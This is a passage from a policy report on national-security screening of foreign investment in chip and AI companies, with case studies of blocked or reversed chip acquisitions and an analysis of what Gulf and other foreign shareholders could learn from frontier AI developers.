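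Britain's National Security and Investment Act names AI as one of 17 sensitive areas, so an AI company can be covered without having anything on an export control list. Buyers, whether British or foreign, must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company in one of these areas. A Tokyo company taking a 10% stake and a board seat in a British AI start-up would not have to notify, but ministers could still call the deal in for review if the stake and the seat gave the buyer material influence over the start-up.

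The Act also covers purchases and licences of assets, including software, algorithms and trade secrets. Ministers could therefore examine a deal in which a foreign company bought a copy of a model's weights but no shares. In 2022 they used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It called in 4.4% of the notifications it reviewed. Over the year it imposed conditions on eight acquisitions and blocked one, which involved a Chinese-backed buyer and the British materials company Versarien.

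Britain is changing the definition of AI in its investment screening rules. The existing rules cover companies that develop AI to identify or track people and objects, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. In its consultation response on the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the UK government decided to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and to exclude most of those that only use them. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the government's planned changes do not include one. The new definition should fit a frontier developer better than the old one while excluding companies such as a shop that uses a licensed chatbot. The changes still needed secondary legislation in late September 2026, according to *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard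 to Predict*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

The British government rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal to create an American-style fast track for accredited investors from allied countries, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*.

In the European Union, each member state decides whether to approve an investment. A 2019 regulation lets governments share information about deals and the European Commission give an opinion, but the Commission cannot block a deal. The regulation lists AI among the technologies that governments may consider. It does not require them to have a screening system, so a buyer could look for a target in a country with weaker rules.

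In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a revised regulation that requires every EU country to screen certain investments, including some in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. It also covers investors based in the EU but controlled from outside it. A company in Tokyo, for example, could no longer avoid the rules by buying through a Dutch subsidiary. Member states have 18 months to prepare after the regulation enters into force, so the new duties will not apply until 2027 at the earliest. National governments will still make the final decision on each investment.

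Japan's thresholds are much lower. Under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, a foreign investor generally needs advance clearance to buy 1% or more of a listed company in a sensitive industry. If the company is unlisted, the investor generally needs clearance to buy any shares from existing Japanese owners or from the company itself. Many investors can use an exemption if they promise not to take a board seat, seek non-public technical information or propose selling the sensitive business. These promises resemble the American test for a passive stake, but in Japan an eligible investor must file unless it makes them.

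Japan has no separate category for AI developers. They usually come under the rules for software and information-processing companies, which apply whether or not a particular model is on an export control list. The coalition that took office in October 2025 promised to create a Japanese committee modelled on CFIUS, to bring more ministries into decisions that only the finance ministry and the ministry responsible for each industry had handled.

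## What happened after governments blocked or reversed chip deals?

Some of the best-documented interventions against foreign buyers involve chips, and the oldest happened long enough ago to show whether Chinese companies got the technology another way. In three of the six cases below, the deal collapsed before the buyer took ownership. In the other three, the buyer had owned the business for between 16 months and about five years.

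| Target | Technology | Buyer | Legal ground | Decision | Held before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aixtron (Germany) | Machines that grow crystal films for chips and LEDs | Fujian Grand Chip | US investment review law | President barred the purchase of the US business, December 2016 | Not held |
| Lattice Semiconductor (US) | Low-power programmable chips | Canyon Bridge | US investment review law | President blocked the deal, September 2017 | Not held |
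| Magnachip (South Korea) | Display-driver and power chips | Wise Road Capital | US investment review law | Parties gave up after CFIUS objected, December 2021 | Not held |
| Newport Wafer Fab (UK) | A factory for power chips | Nexperia, owned by China's Wingtech | National Security and Investment Act | Order to sell 86%, November 2022 | 16 months |
| Emcore's chip business (US) | Indium phosphide laser chips | HieFo | US investment review law | President ordered a sale, January 2026 | 20 months |
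| Nexperia (Netherlands) | Basic transistors, diodes and logic chips | Wingtech | Goods Availability Act, an emergency supply law | Minister restricted changes to the company, September 2025 | About 5 years |

### Aixtron and its Chinese competitors

Aixtron, based near Aachen, makes machines for metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD). Each machine heats a wafer in a sealed chamber and feeds in gases containing metals such as gallium. The gases react on the hot surface and leave a thin crystal film. The operator builds a device by growing one film on top of another. Much of the skill is in keeping the heat and gas flow so even that every wafer comes out the same. In 2016 the machines were best known for making LEDs, but gallium nitride, the material in blue and white LEDs, is also useful in military radar and power electronics.

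Late in 2015 San'an Optoelectronics, a large Chinese LED maker, cut back a big order with Aixtron, and Aixtron's share price slumped. In May 2016 the investment fund Fujian Grand Chip offered about €670 million for the weakened company. The New York Times later reported financial links between the fund and San'an. Germany approved the purchase in September and withdrew its approval in October.

On 2 December President Obama barred the fund from buying Aixtron's American business, which, according to the law firm Steptoe, made roughly 20% of Aixtron's sales. The order did not cover the rest of the company (National Law Review, 2016). It applied to American patents and patent applications but not to Aixtron's shares, according to LEDinside's *Obama Blocks Grand Chip Investment Acquisition of Aixtron*. In theory the fund could have bought everything else, but its offer depended on American approval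 and lapsed within a week.

The government said it was concerned about know-how, specifically the military uses of Aixtron's "overall technical body of knowledge and experience", to which the American business contributed (Semiconductor Today, 2016). Inverardi and Bartz, reporting for Reuters, thought the government was mainly worried about knowledge of how to produce gallium nitride.

A Chinese toolmaker, AMEC, was already working on the same kind of machine. Gerald Yin, a former Applied Materials executive, had founded it in Shanghai in 2004 with other engineers returning from the US. LEDinside (2013) reported that AMEC had shipped an MOCVD machine to a customer's LED production line in China by March 2013. Its second model, the Prismo A7, came out in 2016 and processed more than twice as many wafers as the first. AMEC had shipped 100 Prismo A7 chambers by October 2017, ten months after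 Obama's order, according to LEDinside's *AMEC Marks A 100-Chamber Shipment Milestone for Prismo A7 MOCVD System* (2017). Each machine holds up to four chambers, so AMEC had shipped at least 25 machines, and San'an was one of the buyers.

Aixtron and the American company Veeco had dominated the market for years. During 2017 AMEC overtook Veeco in number of units, according to Buildings' *Landscape shifts in LED manufacturing equipment sector*. An analyst quoted in Compound Semiconductor's *China MOCVD players break Veeco Aixtron dominance* thought Aixtron might be starting to accept that Chinese competition would force it out of the gallium nitride LED market. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that AMEC succeeded mostly in China because patents made it hard to ship machines abroad.

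### How much delay did the Aixtron block cause?

Obama's decision to block the Chinese bid for Aixtron probably had no effect on China's progress in LED machines. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC had already launched its Prismo A7, and a Chinese owner could hardly have moved Aixtron's methods to China and built a better machine by the end of 2017. AMEC had also gained much of its general toolmaking experience by hiring people years earlier, which no review of the Aixtron bid could have affected.

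The machines for power and radar chips matter more because those uses worried Washington. AMEC began supplying a model for gallium nitride power chips only in the early 2020s, around six years after the block. AMEC remains small in this business. Its sales of all MOCVD equipment were about 380 million yuan (roughly €50 million) in 2024, while Aixtron's *Annual Report 2025* gives Aixtron's 2024 revenue as €633 million. Part of the difference comes from a weak LED market, where AMEC is strongest, but Aixtron clearly kept most of the business outside LEDs.

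The delay for these machines could be anything from zero to several years. Treating six years as the delay assumes that a Chinese-owned Aixtron could have passed on everything at once. But its engineers were in Germany and might have left, and the German government could have restricted what they sent abroad.

The block could have helped AMEC. If San'an's associates had bought Aixtron, San'an might have ordered Aixtron machines in 2017, and AMEC would have lost one of its main customers just as its new model went on sale. Chinese local governments had also subsidised LED makers' purchases of MOCVD machines, and CSET finds that American export controls now push Chinese chip factories towards domestic toolmakers. AMEC's growth reflects all of these influences, and nobody has measured their separate effects.

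After the block, Chinese companies could still buy Aixtron's machines, subject to export licences, and learn to grow gallium nitride on them. The block denied them control over the company that makes the machines, which matters most if a government later stops the sales.

Aixtron did well without Chinese money. Its revenue rose from just under €200 million in 2016 to €557 million in 2025, when its operating profit was 18% of sales. It had moved towards power electronics and lasers, where demand grew. Magnachip's history shows that a blocked company cannot count on doing this well.

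### Lattice and Magnachip

Lattice, based in Oregon, makes programmable chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. In November 2016, Canyon Bridge, a California fund with money from the Chinese state, agreed to buy it for $1.3 billion. The parties filed with CFIUS three times. President Trump blocked the deal in September 2017, and the Treasury cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role and the US government's use of Lattice products. Within two weeks, Canyon Bridge had agreed to buy a British chip designer instead.

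Lattice's revenue nearly doubled, from $386 million in 2017 to $737 million in 2023, before falling back in a weak market. Chinese companies such as Gowin and Anlogic were already developing small programmable chips when Canyon Bridge made its offer. Anlogic listed in Shanghai in 2021 and had sales of about a billion yuan the following year, a little under a quarter of Lattice's. So China had a domestic source of comparable simple chips within about five years of the block, but from companies that had started before it. Buying Lattice would have given Chinese makers a large patent portfolio and mature design software, which customers need to program the chips. The block quite possibly delayed Chinese makers' software by several years, but sales figures can't show whether it did.

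In March 2021, Wise Road, a Beijing private equity firm, agreed to buy the chipmaker Magnachip for $1.4 billion. Almost all of Magnachip's operations were in South Korea, but CFIUS claimed the power to review the deal because the company was incorporated in Delaware and listed in New York. The companies had not filed for review, and CFIUS asked them to. In August it told them that the deal posed a security risk, and in December they abandoned it, so the president never had to issue an order. South Korea had meanwhile classified Magnachip's OLED display driver chips as a national core technology, so the sale would have needed South Korean approval too.

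The company's revenue fell afterwards, from $474 million in 2021 to about $230 million in 2023, as orders from its main South Korean display customer declined. It opened a Chinese subsidiary to sell display chips to panel makers there, but closed the display business in 2025. By then, Chinese designers were supplying Chinese panel makers with similar chips.

The technology the two governments had protected therefore ended up in a discontinued product line. The block may still have helped, because Wise Road might otherwise have moved the designs to China in 2022, when they were worth more, and Chinese competitors might have caught up a year or two sooner. But Magnachip's shareholders lost an offer of $29 a share, and by 2025 the shares traded at a few dollars. The customer's decision probably did more damage than the lost sale, though a richer owner might have kept the business going.

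### Undoing a purchase: Newport and HieFo

Newport Wafer Fab is a large chip factory in South Wales. Nexperia, which was already a customer and owned 14%, bought the rest in July 2021. Britain's investment screening law took effect six months later, but it let ministers review deals made since November 2020. They began reviewing the purchase in May 2022 and ordered Nexperia that November to sell at least 86%. The American company Vishay agreed to pay $177 million and took over in March 2024. Nexperia had owned the factory for 32 months by then, 16 of them after the order.

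In their order, British ministers warned mostly that Nexperia might restart the Newport factory's work on compound semiconductors, which combine several elements and suit high-power uses, and gain the know-how. They also mentioned access to other companies in the local cluster. Nexperia had largely not acquired this knowledge yet, so a sale could still keep it from doing so. Vishay has since announced a £250 million investment, partly for silicon carbide chips.

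The HieFo case involved a much smaller purchase and is more closely related to AI. Emcore, a New Jersey company, sold its indium phosphide chip business in April 2024 for $2.92 million. These chips produce the light that carries data through optical fibres, including between the computers in AI data centres. The buyer, HieFo, was a new company controlled by a Chinese citizen. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blocks HieFo from acquiring Emcore chip assets over national security concerns*, HieFo's chief executive had been Emcore's vice president of engineering. HieFo also rehired key scientists, engineers and operators (Duffy, Slack and colleagues, 2026, *Trump Blocks $2.9M Chip Deal Over National Security Concerns*).

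The parties filed with CFIUS only after its staff had noticed the completed deal. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Treasury named two risks: access to Emcore's intellectual property and expertise, and diversion of the chips away from the United States.

President Trump's order of 2 January 2026 gave HieFo 180 days to sell everything it had bought. The White House's *REGARDING THE ACQUISITION OF CERTAIN ASSETS OF EMCORE CORPORATION BY HIEFO CORPORATION* sets out how this would work:

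- Until the sale, HieFo must keep outsiders away from the technology and certify every week that it is complying.
- CFIUS has 30 days to object to a proposed buyer and may consider the buyer's ties to HieFo's officers and employees.
- After the sale, HieFo must certify that it has handed over or destroyed the intellectual property, including copies, and CFIUS may order an audit.

Two months later Semtech (2026), an American chipmaker, announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million, nearly 12 times what the assets had cost. The sellers evidently did not have to accept a low price, perhaps because AI data centres had raised demand for the chips. Semtech kept the factory in Alhambra, California, and began hiring to expand it.

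The sale removed the risk of diverted supply, since an American company now decides who gets the chips. The risk to know-how is different, because the order does not cover what HieFo's employees had learned. But many of them already knew the technology from working at Emcore before the deal. Emcore was shutting the business down, so blocking the deal in 2024 might have sent them looking for work elsewhere, whereas the eventual sale kept the business and its factory in American hands.

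### What a forced sale cannot return

A government can trace shares, machines and patents, and a court can order an owner to transfer them, but an engineer who has spent a year correcting faults in a production line can't give back that experience. The new owner doesn't get exclusive use of it either, because if the engineer goes to work for the former owner, both companies have the knowledge.

How much a late order to sell protects depends on how quickly the buyer learns. In an invented example, a buyer learns 5% of the know-how it still lacks each month, so after n months it has learned 1 − 0.95ⁿ of the total. If the order comes after 16 months, as at Newport, the buyer has already learned 56%. If the sale takes until month 32, the share rises to 81%. After five years it is 95%, and little remains to protect except future work. Blocking the deal at the start would have prevented the buyer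 from learning any of it through ownership.

In practice, buyers don't learn at a steady rate. At Newport the sensitive work had not yet restarted, while a small team such as HieFo's may know nearly everything on the first day. Orders can also limit the loss of knowledge by restricting the owner's access before a sale, but only if the owner cooperates. Kirkland & Ellis report that the Chinese company Suirui failed to comply with a 2025 order to sell Jupiter Systems, which it had bought in 2020. The Justice Department had to sue, and a federal court granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward.

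### Nexperia and the cost of acting late

Nexperia, once part of Philips, makes simple chips in enormous quantities for cars and consumer electronics. Wingtech bought it in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The Netherlands had no general investment screening law at the time. The law it later passed applies retroactively only to deals made since September 2020, and Wingtech had gained control before then.

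American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in the job. Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) reported the warning, citing court papers. Zhang also controlled Wingtech, which was on a list of companies under American export restrictions. At the end of September, Washington extended those restrictions to the listed companies' subsidiaries.

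On 30 September the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency supply law unused since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang, improperly transferred "product assets, funds, technology, and knowledge to a foreign entity". The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, but did not make Wingtech sell the company. In a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

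China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan that cuts, packages and tests the chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers around the world scrambled to find supplies, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October. On 19 November, seven weeks after invoking the law, the Dutch minister suspended the order and called the step constructive.

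By then the company was splitting in two. The Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese managers no longer followed its instructions. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation and said the split had severely disrupted production and put customer deliveries at risk, the trade publication Just Auto reported.

The Chinese side set about replacing the wafers. According to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, managers set up their own computer systems, signed contracts with Chinese wafer suppliers and moved production to 12-inch wafers, which yield more than twice as many chips as 8-inch wafers. In August 2026 Nexperia China announced that it had rebuilt a domestic 12-inch supply chain after 330 days without foreign wafers, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China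 rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). The local head told Yicai in September that all three main product lines would have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year.

The company made these claims itself while trying to win back customers. Even so, less than a year is plausible, because the chips are simple, Chinese factories had spare wafer capacity, and Nexperia China already knew the products and the customers. It had lacked one stage of production, and the break with head office made finding a replacement urgent. For this technology, the intervention seems to have made the Chinese business more independent.

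The dispute has also been expensive for both owners and managers. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93% in the first nine months of 2026, and it made a loss. It is suing in China for 8 billion yuan and the return of control of Nexperia, and a Chinese court has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others over an alleged rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In November the Amsterdam court threatened Wingtech with fines of up to €300 million if it obstructs Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials now in charge are looking for new investors and adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

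An earlier refusal would not have removed all of these risks. The Dongguan plant would still have been in China, and Beijing could have stopped its exports for some other reason. But the plant's managers would have had no Chinese parent company to support them against head office. The Dutch government also believed that technology was leaving the company in 2025, so doing nothing would have done harm too. By then, separating Nexperia from its owner had become more disruptive because the owner had been running the company for five years.

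### Factories, tools and years of practice

Chipmaking know-how is difficult to use without a factory. A company that loses one must find another, fit it with machines from a small number of suppliers and adjust hundreds of production steps until most of the chips work. The factories at Newport and Alhambra stayed where they were when their owners changed, so even a late order took a valuable factory away from the buyer, whatever its engineers had learned. AMEC was nine years old when it announced its first MOCVD shipment, which gives a sense of how long starting again can take.

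Reversing the sale of an AI developer would recover less than reversing a chip deal. An owner could copy a model's weights within hours and run them in a rented data centre, and an audit could not prove that no copy remained. Training methods require large numbers of chips, but a rival with its own data centre could apply a better method to its next training run.

A forced sale would still cut the former owner off from the developer's next models, and existing models quickly become outdated. If Chinese developers are about eight months behind, a stolen copy of the best American model would put them about eight months ahead of where they would otherwise be. After that, what their researchers had learned about training would matter more than the copy.

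## What can foreign shareholders learn from a frontier AI company?

What a foreign fund can learn from owning shares in an AI developer depends on the rights and contracts that come with the shares. The shares alone do not give the fund a copy of the models or a description of how the developer trains them.

### What comes with a stake

A large investor in a private company usually receives regular accounts and a budget. At an AI developer, the investor can use these to see how much the company plans to spend on computing and estimate roughly how large its next models might be. Many investors can also visit the company and question its managers, but standard American venture contracts let the company withhold trade secrets. These rights usually end when the company lists on a stock exchange.

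A director learns much more, because a board deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on training a model needs to know what the researchers expect to work and what has already failed. Delaware courts have often allowed an investment fund to see what its director sees, unless the company has arranged otherwise. A board observer hears the same discussions but has no vote and ordinarily lacks a director's legal duty of loyalty to the company.

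The table assumes a developer whose business brings smaller stakes under CFIUS review, and an investor that does not gain control.

| What the investor gets | What it could learn | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and regular accounts | Revenue, costs and spending on computing | No |
| A board or observer seat | Strategy, research priorities, plans for large training runs | Yes |
| Technical briefings | How the company builds and trains its models | Yes, if they include protected technical information |
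| Early access to a model | What the model can do, and outputs for training another model | Usually not |
| A licence or joint project | Whatever the contract allows, possibly including weights | Usually not |
| A contract to host the models abroad | Possibly the weights, through physical access to the machines | Usually not |

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI shows how much access a contract can add to a shareholding. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI and could use its models and products until 2032. It also had rights to some of OpenAI's confidential research methods for a shorter period. These rights came from the contract, so a foreign company could negotiate a similar licence without buying shares, and CFIUS would then normally have no investment to review.

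Other legal restrictions cover part of this gap, and they apply regardless of the size of anyone's stake. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors before its listing. Some foreign nationals may need government authorisation to see its technology or source code, even inside the United States. A Justice Department rule also restricts the transfer of certain data to investors in China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the department lifted the restrictions.

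### Who owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor set up in 2024, has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its founding partners were the state fund Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic and a $122 billion round at OpenAI, and joined a $20 billion round at xAI. Those amounts are totals from all investors, and MGX's own contributions are not public.

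| Investor | Company | When it invested | Amount or stake made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | Several rounds, and the November 2026 listing | Paper gain of about $20 billion |
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | From October 2024 | None |
| MGX (UAE) | xAI | December 2024 and January 2026 | None |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | From September 2025 | None |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 and January 2026 | None |
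| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Co-led rounds in February and May 2026 | None |
| DAMAC (UAE) | Anthropic | From 2024 | $50 million for its first shares |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | Early 2026 | $3 billion |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI | From 2024 | About 11% at the end of 2025 |

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and later went public, so xAI's investors now hold shares in a larger company that also builds rockets and satellites.

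MGX's $20 billion gain sets a minimum for its Anthropic stake, because the shares must have been worth at least as much as the gain. Anthropic was then valued at just under $1.8 trillion, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026), so the stake was at least 1.1%. If MGX had paid half the closing price on average, its shares would have been worth $40 billion, or about 2.2% of Anthropic.

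Foreign investors have also bought Anthropic shares from other shareholders. DAMAC, a Dubai property group, bought its first 1.67 million shares from the bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. A Mubadala company bought about $500 million of shares from the same estate. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, so a developer can screen some investors itself.

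Announcements of funding rounds rarely mention voting or information rights. GIC (2026), for example, names MGX and the Singaporean fund Temasek as significant investors in Anthropic's May round but doesn't give the amounts or terms of their investments. In a memo that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek purely financial investment from the Gulf. He was describing an intention, and he wrote the memo before the largest rounds.

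Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated in litigation with Elon Musk that investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made non-passive investments in its competitors. MGX has also invested in two of OpenAI's main competitors. If OpenAI applies the rule to MGX, the fund either receives no confidential information from OpenAI or has only passive stakes in the other two. Whatever CFIUS requires, all three developers also have a commercial reason to keep their methods from a shareholder that funds their rivals.

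### Microsoft's investment in G42

American officials feared that G42 would pass American technology on to China, because the company used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and had owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser.

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. The New York Times reported that G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in a binding agreement, whose full text is not public.

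CFIUS had no role, because an American company was investing abroad. The US government had influence because Microsoft needed export licences to send advanced chips to the UAE.

The conditions dealt with two risks. Chinese equipment in G42's data centres might have given its makers access to American technology, and G42's staff or business partners might have passed the technology on deliberately. Removing the equipment addresses only the first risk. Smith's board seat helps somewhat with the second, since he can ask about partners and contracts, but he is unlikely to notice an engineer copying files. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties for a breach through arbitration in London, which leaves enforcement largely to a company that wants to keep G42 as a customer.

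G42 broke at least some of its Chinese ties. Its chief executive announced in late 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware, and G42 later told the Financial Times that it had sold its Chinese investments. However, its technology fund reportedly passed to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investor linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. If so, G42 gave up the shares while people close to it kept an interest in the same Chinese companies.

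In 2025 the US government approved large chip shipments to Microsoft's data centres in the UAE and then to G42 itself. Officials may have concluded that the safeguards worked, but the administration also wanted the Gulf to buy American technology. The approvals are therefore weak evidence of whether G42 kept its promises. Most of the public evidence comes from G42 and Microsoft, which both benefit if people believe G42 kept them.

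### G42's stake in Cerebras

CFIUS reviewed G42's investment in Cerebras, a Californian company that makes unusually large AI chips. CFIUS keeps filings confidential, but Cerebras disclosed this one when it applied for a stock market listing in September 2024.

G42 provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. It already owned a small stake and had agreed to buy another $335 million of shares. After notifying CFIUS, the companies changed the agreement so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, and argued that CFIUS had no power to review the purchase.

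By giving up its votes, G42 made it harder to argue that it would control Cerebras. This mattered less under the test for smaller stakes, which does not depend on ordinary shareholder votes.

The review held up the listing until Cerebras announced on 31 March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. In October Cerebras withdrew its filing to go public, just after raising $1.1 billion privately. The non-voting shares probably kept G42 out of Cerebras's formal decisions, but outsiders can't tell what risk CFIUS saw or whether it imposed other conditions.

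G42 had already learned a good deal as a Cerebras customer. In 2023 a G42 company, an Abu Dhabi university and Cerebras trained Jais, an Arabic and English language model, on a supercomputer that Cerebras had built for G42. Working with Cerebras's engineers on a training run probably taught G42 more than a small shareholding could have, and blocking the share purchase would not have stopped that work. What Chinese developers might gain depended more on what G42 might do with the machines and experience it was paying for, which a review of its shareholding could not settle.

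### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $83 each. MGX added to its stake in the offering. Foreigners can now buy Anthropic shares through an ordinary broker.

These shares give buyers very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out several classes of share:

- Class A, the kind sold to the public, has one vote per share.
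- Class N gives the same claim on profits but ordinarily has no vote. Anthropic's business partners are the main holders.
- A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.
- Class T lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect most of the board.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote fills three of the seven board seats and the trust fills the other four. The founders can win all three seats in the general vote with their one share, so even a foreign fund that bought every Class A share could not elect a director by itself.

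In a private sale alongside Anthropic's listing, seven technology companies paid a total of $26 billion for Class N shares. Google was one of them, and owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, including the shares it bought in the sale. Amazon, which also holds Class N shares, owned 14.6%. Another buyer was TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Its shares do not entitle it to see Anthropic's models. TSMC may learn about the next generation of AI hardware from its customers' orders, whether or not it owns shares.

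A listed company must publish much of what private investors used to receive in confidence. Anthropic disclosed roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. A Chinese developer can read those figures for free and use them to estimate how much computing Anthropic expects to need. American securities rules also generally stop listed companies from giving important information to favoured shareholders before everyone else. The listing may have reduced the advantage that MGX and other early investors had over the public.

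Foreign owners are also harder to identify. Investors generally have to identify themselves once they own more than 5% of a class of voting shares, which in Anthropic's case would cost tens of billions of dollars. Large investment managers report their American shares every quarter, but smaller foreign buyers may never appear in a public filing. An anonymous shareholder with no special rights can currently learn little beyond what is in the prospectus, but this anonymity would be a serious problem if owning shares gave access to technical secrets.

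### Money, data centres and influence

An investor can influence a company without a board seat if the company expects to need the investor's money again. Amodei wrote in his memo that the promise of investment in future rounds would give Gulf governments soft power over Anthropic. He still wanted the money, because he thought that the region could supply more than $100 billion and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it.

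The listing weakened both sides of that argument. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, and Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. With that much demand, one fund would gain little influence by threatening to stay away, and Anthropic would hardly have missed its money if CFIUS had turned it away. Smaller developers have fewer alternatives, and even Anthropic might need Gulf investors again if share prices fell sharply while its computing bills were coming due.

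Suppliers may have more influence than pure investors. Zinner describes contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it misses a rent payment. He notes that this does not prove a supplier has used its rights to pressure the company. A foreign state that provides land, electricity and buildings for data centres could be in a similar position.

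Gulf investors are buying stakes in frontier AI companies that also plan to build data centres in their countries. In May 2025, OpenAI and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre project in Abu Dhabi, seven months after MGX first invested in OpenAI. In November 2025, xAI agreed to build a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia with Humain, which bought a $3 billion stake in xAI soon afterwards. The timing does not show that either investor influenced where the data centres went. Cheap energy and the host governments' willingness to pay could explain both choices.

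Running a closed model in a data centre requires putting its weights on machines there. Someone with physical access to those machines might try to copy the weights, and the host government could threaten to cut off the power. Smith told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault" to protect weights in the UAE, including physical separation from the rest of the site. A fund that owns shares but no data centre has no comparable access. CFIUS can review some foreign investment in American data centres, as PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) explains, but it cannot review a site in Abu Dhabi unless the project also involves a foreign stake in an American business.

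Supporters of these partnerships expect the United States to gain more influence over its Gulf partners than they gain over American companies. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued in 2025 that refusing to supply the Gulf would push it towards Huawei. A country that builds its data centres around American chips and cloud software needs American companies for replacements and upgrades, and the US government can stop those sales. Microsoft's deal with G42 gives this view some support, since G42 gave up Chinese equipment to get American technology.

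The G42 case is weaker as an argument for letting Gulf funds own shares in American developers. G42 changed its suppliers because it wanted chips and cloud services, and the US could have demanded that change even if no Gulf fund owned shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. The shareholdings probably help the commercial relationship and give the funds a reason to want American developers to succeed. But a fund can sell listed shares in days, while replacing the chips and software in a large data centre could take years.

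### Have shareholders leaked frontier AI?

Some of the best-documented AI leaks came through users and employees. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 an employee of an early-access customer leaked a version of a model made by the French developer Mistral. In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers while he was working with Chinese start-ups.

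None of the three cases required a shareholding. The Mistral case is the most relevant to investors, because a developer might well offer early access to a shareholder that is also a customer. If that access includes weights, any of the shareholder's employees who can open the files could leak them, even if its stake is passive.

These cases cannot show that shareholders are harmless, because information from a board meeting is much harder to trace than leaked weights or copied files. Leaked weights are easy to recognise once they appear online, and Google could check which files Ding had copied. But if a director mentioned that a developer had spent three months on a training method and then abandoned it, a rival that heard this could avoid losing the same three months. To everyone else, it would look as though the rival's researchers had made a good choice.

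## What do American limits on investment in Chinese AI forbid?

Americans may not buy private stakes in Chinese companies that develop AI for military use or state surveillance, or that train very large models. They may invest in many smaller developers but must report each deal to the Treasury afterwards. These rules took effect on 2 January 2025. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing them with a ban covering Chinese developers of any kind of AI.

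CFIUS examines deals one at a time, but no committee approves outbound investments in advance. Investors work out for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or neither, and the Treasury doesn't offer advisory opinions on particular deals.

### More than money

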